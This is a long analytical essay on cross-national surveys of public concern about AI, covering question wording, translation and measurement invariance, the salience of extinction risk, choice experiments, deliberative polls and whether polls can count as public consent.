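| Country | More concerned | More excited | Both equally | No answer | Trust own country to regulate AI | Have heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 38% | 1% | 44% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 37% | 2% | 37% | 45% |
| Australia | 49% | 13% | 38% | 0% | 65% | 44% |
| Greece | 47% | 10% | 39% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Canada | 45% | 9% | 45% | 1% | 64% | 41% |
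| Japan | 28% | 16% | 55% | 1% | 41% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 36% | 20% | 46% | 17% |
| Israel | 21% | 29% | 34% | 16% | 72% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 39% | 26% | 89% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 61% | 1% | 55% | 21% |

The widest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by University of Melbourne researchers with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. They questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how worried, optimistic and excited people felt about AI, and counted everyone who felt an emotion at least moderately. In emerging economies, 74% were excited and 56% worried, compared with 51% and 64% in advanced economies. India was the most optimistic country and Australia the least. In China, more than 80% were excited and 43% worried.

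Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average across 30 countries in 2025, 52% were excited about products and services that use AI and 53% said AI made them nervous. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must have said both.

A ranking of countries by worry about AI depends heavily on the question asked. Only 28% of Japanese adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited, one of the lower figures, but 70% of those in the Melbourne survey were worried. Most Japanese respondents told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. Someone who is moderately worried and moderately excited counts as worried in the Melbourne survey but not as "more concerned" in Pew's.

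### Why some countries are more hopeful

One explanation is that people in poorer or fast-growing countries expect to gain more from AI. Ipsos found that the countries where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of people in emerging economies expected benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced ones. Concern about its risks was almost identical, at 78% and 79%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful in places with, for example, few doctors.

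This explanation works less well for China. Chinese respondents averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale of expected benefits, and Colombians averaged 3.9. Yet 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 39% of Colombians. Their views differed more on the risks (3.1 in China and 3.8 in Colombia, out of five) and on whether current laws made AI safe (5.2 and 4.0, out of seven). People can also be hopeful about the economy and still worry about losing their jobs. Job loss was the top concern, or tied for it, in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In almost all other countries, the top concern was cybersecurity or the loss of human contact.

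The Chinese figures fit a second explanation, that people worry less when they trust their government to regulate AI. Pew's results also support it. Across all 25 countries, the share of people who are mainly concerned tends to be lower where more people trust their own country to regulate AI. The correlation is about −0.5, so trust accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in concern between countries. The same link appears among individuals in 19 countries, where people who were mainly excited were more likely to trust their country on AI than those who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the mainly excited did, compared with 16% of the mainly concerned.

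There are clear exceptions, however. Australians and Canadians trust their countries to regulate AI and are among the most concerned. Nigerians are among the least concerned, although fewer than half of them trust Nigeria to regulate it. Enthusiasm for AI may also lead people to trust their country to regulate it, rather than the reverse.

Age explains less of the difference between countries. In 18 of Pew's 25 countries, adults aged 50 and over were more likely to be mainly concerned than those under 35, so a young population should lower a country's total. In Greece, the figures were 59% for the older group and 18% for the younger. But even among Italians under 35, 34% were mainly concerned, compared with 19% of Indians of all ages, and age cannot explain that difference. In the United States, the gap between old and young was only seven points, which, compared with the gap in Greece, suggests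 that the pessimism among young Americans is unusual.

Surveys give contradictory evidence about how exposure to AI relates to concern about it. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies used AI more (80% used it at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced economies) and were more hopeful. But Pew found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, and that countries where more people had heard a lot were, if anything, more concerned. That correlation was about 0.36, which could be chance with only 25 countries. Within many countries, the pattern was the opposite. For example, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

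### Who answers in poorer countries

These surveys contradict each other partly because they reached different people. Pew sent interviewers to people's homes in India, where 35% of adults said they had heard nothing at all about AI and another 19% gave no answer. In the online Melbourne survey, 92% of Indian respondents used AI regularly and 87% had a university degree, so they don't represent the average Indian.

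The Melbourne samples from emerging economies contained too many graduates, which probably makes poorer countries look more hopeful than they are. Across the whole sample, people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as those with low incomes. Gillespie and colleagues knew about the excess of graduates, so they repeated the analysis with controls for age and education, and the differences between countries remained. That is reassuring, but the controls only adjust for differences among people who took the survey. Villagers without an internet connection could not have answered, and they may differ from the few online respondents who have no degree.

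Pew's method also varies by country. It telephoned people in Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe, interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer countries, and used a largely online panel in the United States. Americans may have found it easier to give negative answers online than Kenyans did to an interviewer in person.

India's large share of missing answers also affects the comparison. Among Indians who answered Pew's question, 26% (19 out of 74) were mainly concerned, which is much closer to Japan's 28% than to South Korea's 16%.

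### Habits of answering

People in some countries are more likely than others to agree with whatever a pollster suggests, or to choose the ends of a scale. Either habit can make countries appear to differ in opinion when they don't.

Pew's questions about trust are a partial check on whether habits of answering explain the results. Only 46% of Nigerians trusted their own country to regulate AI, so many were willing to answer negatively, even though the 79% who trusted each of the United States and China could suggest a habit of giving positive answers. Japanese respondents mostly avoided strong answers about their own country, with 7% choosing "a lot of trust" and 7% "no trust at all", but 39% chose "no trust at all" for China. These habits may still shift the results by several points, but they don't overwhelm people's opinions.

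Translation can have a similar effect. The French word *concerné* usually means affected or involved, so a translator has to choose another word for "concerned", which may be slightly stronger or weaker than the English. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the questions and different ones translate them back into English. This catches wrong meanings, but it can easily miss a word that is slightly too strong, because the second translator may still turn it back into the original English word.

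In countries where the government promotes AI and punishes critics, people may also hide their doubts. This may affect the Chinese results, although an online questionnaire is less intimidating than an interviewer who visits in person. Researchers can test for it with a list experiment, in which no one has to reveal their answer to the sensitive question. They show half the sample four statements and ask each person only how many apply to them, then show the other half the same four plus "AI worries me". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, the difference implies that about 60% are worried. If only 43% say so when asked directly, many are hiding their view. Political caution is unlikely to explain all the optimism in emerging economies, since people are also hopeful in countries such as Brazil and South Africa, where they criticise the government freely.

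### Concern alone or the difference

Some analysts rank countries by nervousness alone, and others subtract excitement from it. India and Israel change places in Pew's results depending on the method:

India: 19% concerned − 16% excited = 3

Israel: 21% concerned − 29% excited = −8

The share of people who were mainly concerned was slightly lower in India than in Israel. Subtracting the share who were mainly excited puts Israel 11 points below India, because that share was nearly twice as high in Israel. On this measure, Israel moves from third-lowest of the 25 countries to lowest, and South Korea moves from lowest to second-lowest. The United States is at or near the top on both measures.

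When a survey asks about nervousness and excitement separately, as the Melbourne one did, subtracting one figure from the other also cancels out the answers of people who say yes to everything, because they add equally to both. But the difference hides strong mixed feelings. A country where 80% are nervous and 80% are excited would score zero, the same as one where 10% feel each emotion.

### Testing whether a scale means the same thing

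Subtraction can't correct for a word that is stronger in one language than in another. Researchers who ask several questions about the same attitude can look for such problems with a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether the questions work the same way in each country. They assume that each answer depends on the underlying attitude like this:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

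The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude becomes one unit stronger. The intercept is the answer someone would give if the attitude were at zero. If the loadings are equal across countries, the scale has metric invariance, and researchers can compare relationships, such as whether people with more trust also show more support in both countries. To compare averages, they also need the intercepts to be equal, in which case the scale has scalar invariance.

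Suppose people in two countries have the same average worry, 3, and the loading is 1 in both. The intercept is 0 in the first country but 0.5 in the second, where "worried" might have been translated with a milder word. The average answers will then be 3.0 and 3.5, so the second country will look more worried although it isn't.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) applies this test to a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Forcing the loadings to be equal across countries lowered a standard measure of the model's fit, which has a maximum of 1, by only 0.002. In the version that treated support as a single attitude, forcing the intercepts to be equal as well lowered the fit by 0.015, more than the 0.01 that researchers usually tolerate. The countries' average levels of support are therefore not strictly comparable, although the links between attitudes within each country are.

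Even different uses of AI can cause this problem. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) compares how threatening people find AI in three areas of use. The loadings were similar enough to compare the areas, but the intercepts met that standard only after the researchers let some of them differ.

Nobody knows whether the averages in most results on public concern about AI would pass a test of invariance. Pew's figure comes from a single question, and the test needs several. Gillespie and colleagues report that their scales were reliable, meaning people answered related questions consistently, but they don't report a test of invariance. *Conditional Values* (2026), which analyses attitudes to AI in 24 countries, includes other checks. Its results barely changed when measures with too few answers in some countries were left out, but it says this does not "establish language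 invariance".

A comparison that fails the test can still be useful. In a study of trust in scientists across 68 countries and regions, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) found that some places changed rank when the scoring method changed. But it also notes that researchers disagree about whether invariance is necessary. Translation is much less likely to have caused a gap as large as the one between Italy and South Korea than a gap of three points.

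Changes within a country are safer to compare, because its language and the way its people answer surveys stay much the same. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. In Brazil it rose from 49% to 75%, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71% to 44%. In South Korea, by contrast, the share who were excited rose from 57% to 75%. Differences in national culture can't explain such large changes in two years.

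### The explanations outside the United States and Britain

Misunderstanding may explain more of the concern in some other countries than it does in the United States. Pew found that people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the 25 countries. In Greece, 52% of people who went online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly. But these groups also differ in age and income, and neither education nor internet use measures what people know about AI.

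Distrust of institutions seems to matter almost everywhere. Gillespie and colleagues modelled trust in AI using data from all 47 countries. The best predictor was whether people thought the laws were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.62. Expected benefits came next (0.23), followed by knowledge and training (0.11) and concern about risks (−0.08). The 0.62 partly reflects overlap between the measures, since having confidence in the organisations that use AI is close to trusting AI itself. In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, perceived risk was the best predictor, but the outcome was support for slowing or banning AI, not trust in it. A person may rely on a chatbot because she trusts the company behind it and still want a ban on more dangerous systems.

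In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer a broader version of this explanation, based on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They found that people with lower incomes were more worried about AI, and they cite other research showing that poorer people distrust institutions more. They suggest that many people see AI as one more part of a system that is failing them. This is plausible, but the people who distrust institutions may not be the same people who worry about AI, even if both attitudes are more common among poorer people. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public, so they had a reason to look for grievances that campaigners could use. None of these surveys directly measured whether people object to having no choice, which is different from distrust.

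Concern about AI's risks is nearly identical in rich and poor countries, which is the best cross-national evidence that people are judging the danger itself. In the Melbourne survey, the share who were concerned ranged only from 67% in China to 87% in Greece, while the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks ranged from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria. People may broadly agree about the dangers but disagree about what they stand to gain. However, respondents were rating 13 risks listed by the researchers, and the list could have prompted the same worries in every country. The list left out AI escaping human control, so the agreement covers dangers such as hacking, false information and job loss, but not loss of control in the system sense.

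## How strongly people hold these views

People can tell a pollster that AI is worrying even if they don't care much about it. To find out how much the worry matters to them, a pollster has to ask them to weigh it against something else, such as other problems, a price or a good counterargument.

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. According to Jain, 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Political scientists use the word "salience" for how high an issue ranks among the things people care or vote about, and the salience of AI in this poll was very low.

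These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue (27 − 25), which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, the rate was about 5% (4% of all voters). So people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a political priority. Because of rounding, the true rate among them could be from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% would be low.

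### Why a feared catastrophe ranks so low

Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Respondents could choose only two issues, so someone who would rank AI third, behind rent and healthcare, looks the same in the results as someone who never thinks about it.

People who expected extinction in Rethink Priorities' polls were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, which suggests that they meant their answer. Some of the 27% still may not have meant theirs. Calling extinction likely is an easy way to express dislike of AI, and a person who really expected it would surely want politicians to focus on it.

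Or respondents may have meant what they said but felt that the danger was remote. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. For most industries, voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. The comparison is imperfect because American parties had fought over abortion for decades and voters knew which side each was on.

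Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the same idea: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own experience. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. The 1983 film *The Day After* did move public opinion about nuclear war, a danger just as extreme. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this apparent exception by saying that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. However, their test measured which messages motivate people, and people can believe a message without being motivated by it.

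In August, Engagious (2026) also tested messages about AI. Its researchers had not expected to need a real example of harm to make catastrophic risks plausible, but they found that adding a story about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, "made a real difference". The story also led people to mention *Terminator* and other films, perhaps because the new script acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction.

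People may also leave AI off their list because they see no way to act on it, like the truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI. In the AP-NORC poll from September, Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Fortune adds that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Someone who trusts neither party on AI has little reason to base her vote on it, even if it frightens her. But many Americans distrust both parties on other issues and still base their votes on those issues.

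A pollster could tell these explanations apart by watching when AI's salience rises. If it rises after a serious accident, the danger had probably seemed remote, and if it rises when a party offers a credible plan, voters had probably lacked a way to act. In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 74% of likely voters said that AI would become a more important political issue.

### What people would give up

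In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control should be a highly important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People rated each goal separately, so they could have rated innovation and competition with China just as highly, but far fewer did. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, so party loyalty doesn't explain why innovation ranked below the other two.

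Some pollsters mention a drawback in the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll added "even if it slows down AI development" to its question on independent safety standards, which 86% supported. This wording tests whether people still support a policy when told of one drawback, but it doesn't specify how large the drawback would be, who would bear it or what they would miss.

The clause also tests the strength of support only if people see slower development as a drawback. In the same poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop developing powerful AI. At least 63% of adults must therefore have both supported the standards and wanted slower development or none (86 + 77 − 100), and for them the clause described a benefit. It tested the support of at most 23% of adults. At least 9% supported the standards without wanting a slowdown or a stop (86 − 77). A harder question would name a drawback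 that most people want to avoid, such as "even if new medicines arrive two years later".

The AI Policy Institute had people choose between two policies, and usually gave them the strongest objection to each. Its survey also shows how far support for a ban depends on the alternative offered.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
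| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the data centre ban fell by a third when people could choose guardrails instead, even though the ban was worded the same both times. Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell even further, from 63% to 21%. As with the pause in Quinnipiac's poll, many people seem to choose a ban only when they aren't offered something milder. The institute also made the milder option attractive, for instance by including retraining for workers in the data centre guardrails.

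The same survey contains some of the most direct questions about loss of control in the system sense. Of the likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Both were agree-or-disagree statements, and neither mentioned any drawbacks. It is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch, so the 86% is weak evidence of how much people would give up to get one.

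Pollsters can also test how strongly people hold a view by showing them arguments against it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read briefings and arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from each side had checked the material. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each counterargument convincing, including one that caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still supported the test. At least 38% must have found even the least persuasive counterargument convincing and supported the test anyway (59 + 79 − 100).

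This is better evidence of a firm opinion than agreement with a statement, because people had just read the best case against it. The result was also stable, at 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control fell a little more, from 81% to 74%. The respondents came from opt-in panels, and because they answered after reading the arguments, the 79% doesn't measure how many of them changed their minds.

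### Choosing between packages

In a choice experiment, a researcher asks people to choose between two imaginary policies at a time, each made up of a few features that vary at random. The researcher can work out from these choices how much people value each feature, without asking them.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, would be written by either governments or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. Everyone made nine choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war, after reading about the benefits and risks in each area.

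Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. One proposal in every pair wins, so safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%.

These figures understate the preference, because in some pairs both proposals aimed at safety. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the researchers never paired a proposal with its twin. Of the seven possible rivals to a safety proposal, three also aimed at safety and four aimed at innovation. Against another safety proposal, it could only win half the time on average. If *p* is how often it beat an innovation proposal, then:

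0.56 = 3/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × *p*

This gives a *p* of about 0.6, meaning that people who had to choose between safety and innovation chose safety about six times in ten when the other features varied at random.

That is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll might suggest. Part of the difference comes from people who weren't paying attention. If a fifth of respondents clicked at random, the rest chose safety about 63% of the time. An average of about 60% could also mean either that everyone leans slightly towards safety, or that a fifth of people always choose it and the others choose it half the time. Each person made nine choices, so researchers could check which is closer to the truth.

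Several results suggest that people weren't just guessing. Those who had earlier called AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, as expected if they were judging the danger. People who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it, contrary to what the deficit model predicts. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference to support for regulation.

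The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), which used a different method, registered voters also split almost evenly (51% to 49%) on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries.

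Lundgren and Tallberg kept the proposals simple enough for people to compare, so none included a price. Economists often include one in choice experiments to calculate how much people would pay for each feature. If the proposals had also varied in their effect on household bills, for example, the results would show how much people would pay for safety.

### Time to learn and argue

A deliberative poll tests opinions more thoroughly. Organisers survey a group that resembles the population, give its members balanced information and time to question experts and talk to each other, and then survey them again. Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions, so that organisers can check whether opinions changed for some other reason.

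This tests the deficit model. It also tests the idea that people make up their answers on the spot, because if they do, the resulting majorities should often shrink or disappear once people have thought about the subject.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran a deliberative poll with Meta in November 2025. A sample of 319 Americans discussed proposals about AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. They received briefing materials with the pros and cons of each proposal, talked in small groups by video and questioned experts who disagreed with each other.

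| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has positive impacts on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| I should control when the glasses process and record | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| The glasses should decide when to record without me | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Workplaces and schools should set the rules there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| There should be no rules for using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |

The top row supports the deficit model, because people thought better of AI after learning about it. The other rows don't, because participants also became keener on controlling AI themselves and on having rules. Their desire for control therefore didn't come from a misunderstanding that a weekend of information could correct.

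About half of the 13-point rise in support for user control came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 10.0% to 1.9%, and if the newly decided had split like those who already had an opinion, total support would have reached 79%. The other half came from a real shift, as support among those with an opinion rose from 81% to 87%. Neither half fits the idea that the first survey recorded empty answers, because the majority grew.

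Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a second forum that month, on AI agents, with 503 people in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about agents doing medical and financial tasks, but became more open to them if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. This is consistent with people caring about control as well as danger, but requiring approval also makes the agent safer, because people can catch its mistakes.

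#### Forty people in Switzerland

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a longer event, held over four days in November 2025. Members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals instead of answering a pollster's questions. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend. A weighted draw selected 40 of them. They heard from a professor at the centre, two members of parliament and a speaker from the organisation CH++, and then agreed on 20 proposals.

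Members said they viewed AI more favourably at the end, but they still wrote that it was a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions on its own. They also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use it. People answering pollsters' open questions have rarely made this demand for consent, but the members had time to work out what they wanted.

People who volunteer for four days of discussion aren't typical. Among the volunteers, 49% had a university education and 7% were on the political right, compared with 44% and 11% of those who answered the questionnaire. The draw corrected much of the difference in education, but it couldn't correct for an interest in AI. The problem is larger when participants select themselves and there is no draw, as in Engaged California, a state programme that any resident could join. Holding AI companies accountable for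 harm was among its three most popular themes, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026).

#### How briefings can steer people

Whoever writes the briefing decides which facts, experts and options people hear about. Meta sells AI glasses, and none of the three proposals about recording was to keep such glasses off the market. The companies behind the forum on AI agents included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, which all have an interest in people using agents, though academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance. At the Swiss assembly, the professor from the organising centre spoke on each of the first two days, and one of the final proposals was long-term funding for AI research, with the centre's own university as an example. Members rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but it would have been hard for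 them to notice if an argument had been left out.

By contrast, the hour-long Harvard talk about extinction, given by an author who thinks AI could kill everyone, left its audience more worried. Kestin and Soares found that people also became more confident in their views, even when their estimate of the risk had not changed. People felt better about AI after events that companies or AI researchers helped to organise, so general feelings about AI seem to depend heavily on who provides the information.

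However, not everyone follows the organisers. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of Stanford's online deliberative polls, links changes of opinion to well-reasoned arguments in particular. Demand for control over AI also persisted or grew even at events whose organisers had reasons to make people comfortable with AI. Organisers could test directly whether they are steering participants by giving half the groups a briefing written by an AI company and the other half one written by its critics. Opinions that were the same in both halves would be very firm.

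These events also cover only some kinds of control. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another event, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed programs that help decide on jobs, healthcare and housing. None of the events centred on AI that people can't stop. In the Swiss questionnaire, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the assembly's five main issues were the role of the state, education, work, labelling and responsible use. We therefore know much less about whether people remain as worried about uncontrollable AI after discussing it at length.

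### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Campaigners who cite a large majority often imply that the public has agreed to something. Lundgren and Tallberg argue more carefully that rules matching what citizens want are more likely to be trusted and obeyed. Dreksler and colleagues describe opinion research as a way to give a voice to people whom AI will affect, though they note that surveys are a limited form of participation. Most people now have less of a voice than surveys would give them. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that a few people inside companies write, behind closed doors, rules for AI that affect millions. A good sample also includes people who would never write to a politician or attend a meeting.

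Defenders of polls can add that no democracy waits for everyone to agree. People can't each have their own safety standards for powerful AI, so some collective decision has to bind people who dislike it. If 86% want such standards, a government that imposes them has a better claim to public agreement than one that refuses.

Answering a survey is very different from giving consent. Respondents don't write the questions, usually can't attach conditions and don't know that anyone will treat their answers as permission. They can't withdraw those answers later, and millions of other people were never asked. The result may also depend on which alternative the question offers. When 57% of voters would ban local data centres in one question and 38% in another, neither figure is obviously what the public agreed to. Elections also bind the losers, but every citizen of voting age can usually take part,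 both sides campaign beforehand, and voters can later reverse the result.

Deliberation answers some of these objections, since its participants know the issues and have heard the other side, but it doesn't help people who didn't take part. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests involving them by publicising the results and the reasons behind them. One can also argue that a representative group reaches the conclusions everyone else would have reached under the same conditions. Even if that is true, hypothetical agreement is weak consent, because everyone else was never asked.

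Some advocates would give deliberating citizens real power. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents the whole of humanity and is independent of governments and AI companies. They think companies and countries would prefer to slow down together but each fears the others will race ahead, so they need someone they trust to confirm that the others are holding back. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for such assemblies, wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to have input into those decisions, a standard no sample can meet.

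The case for relying on polls is weakest when people could each decide for themselves. Suppose 70% of a city's residents approve of shops using face recognition. Their approval may justify a law that permits it, but someone from the other 30% who walks into a shop still hasn't agreed to a face scan. Polls are more convincing as evidence that consent is missing. If 70% of residents object, no shop can plausibly claim that its customers have agreed.
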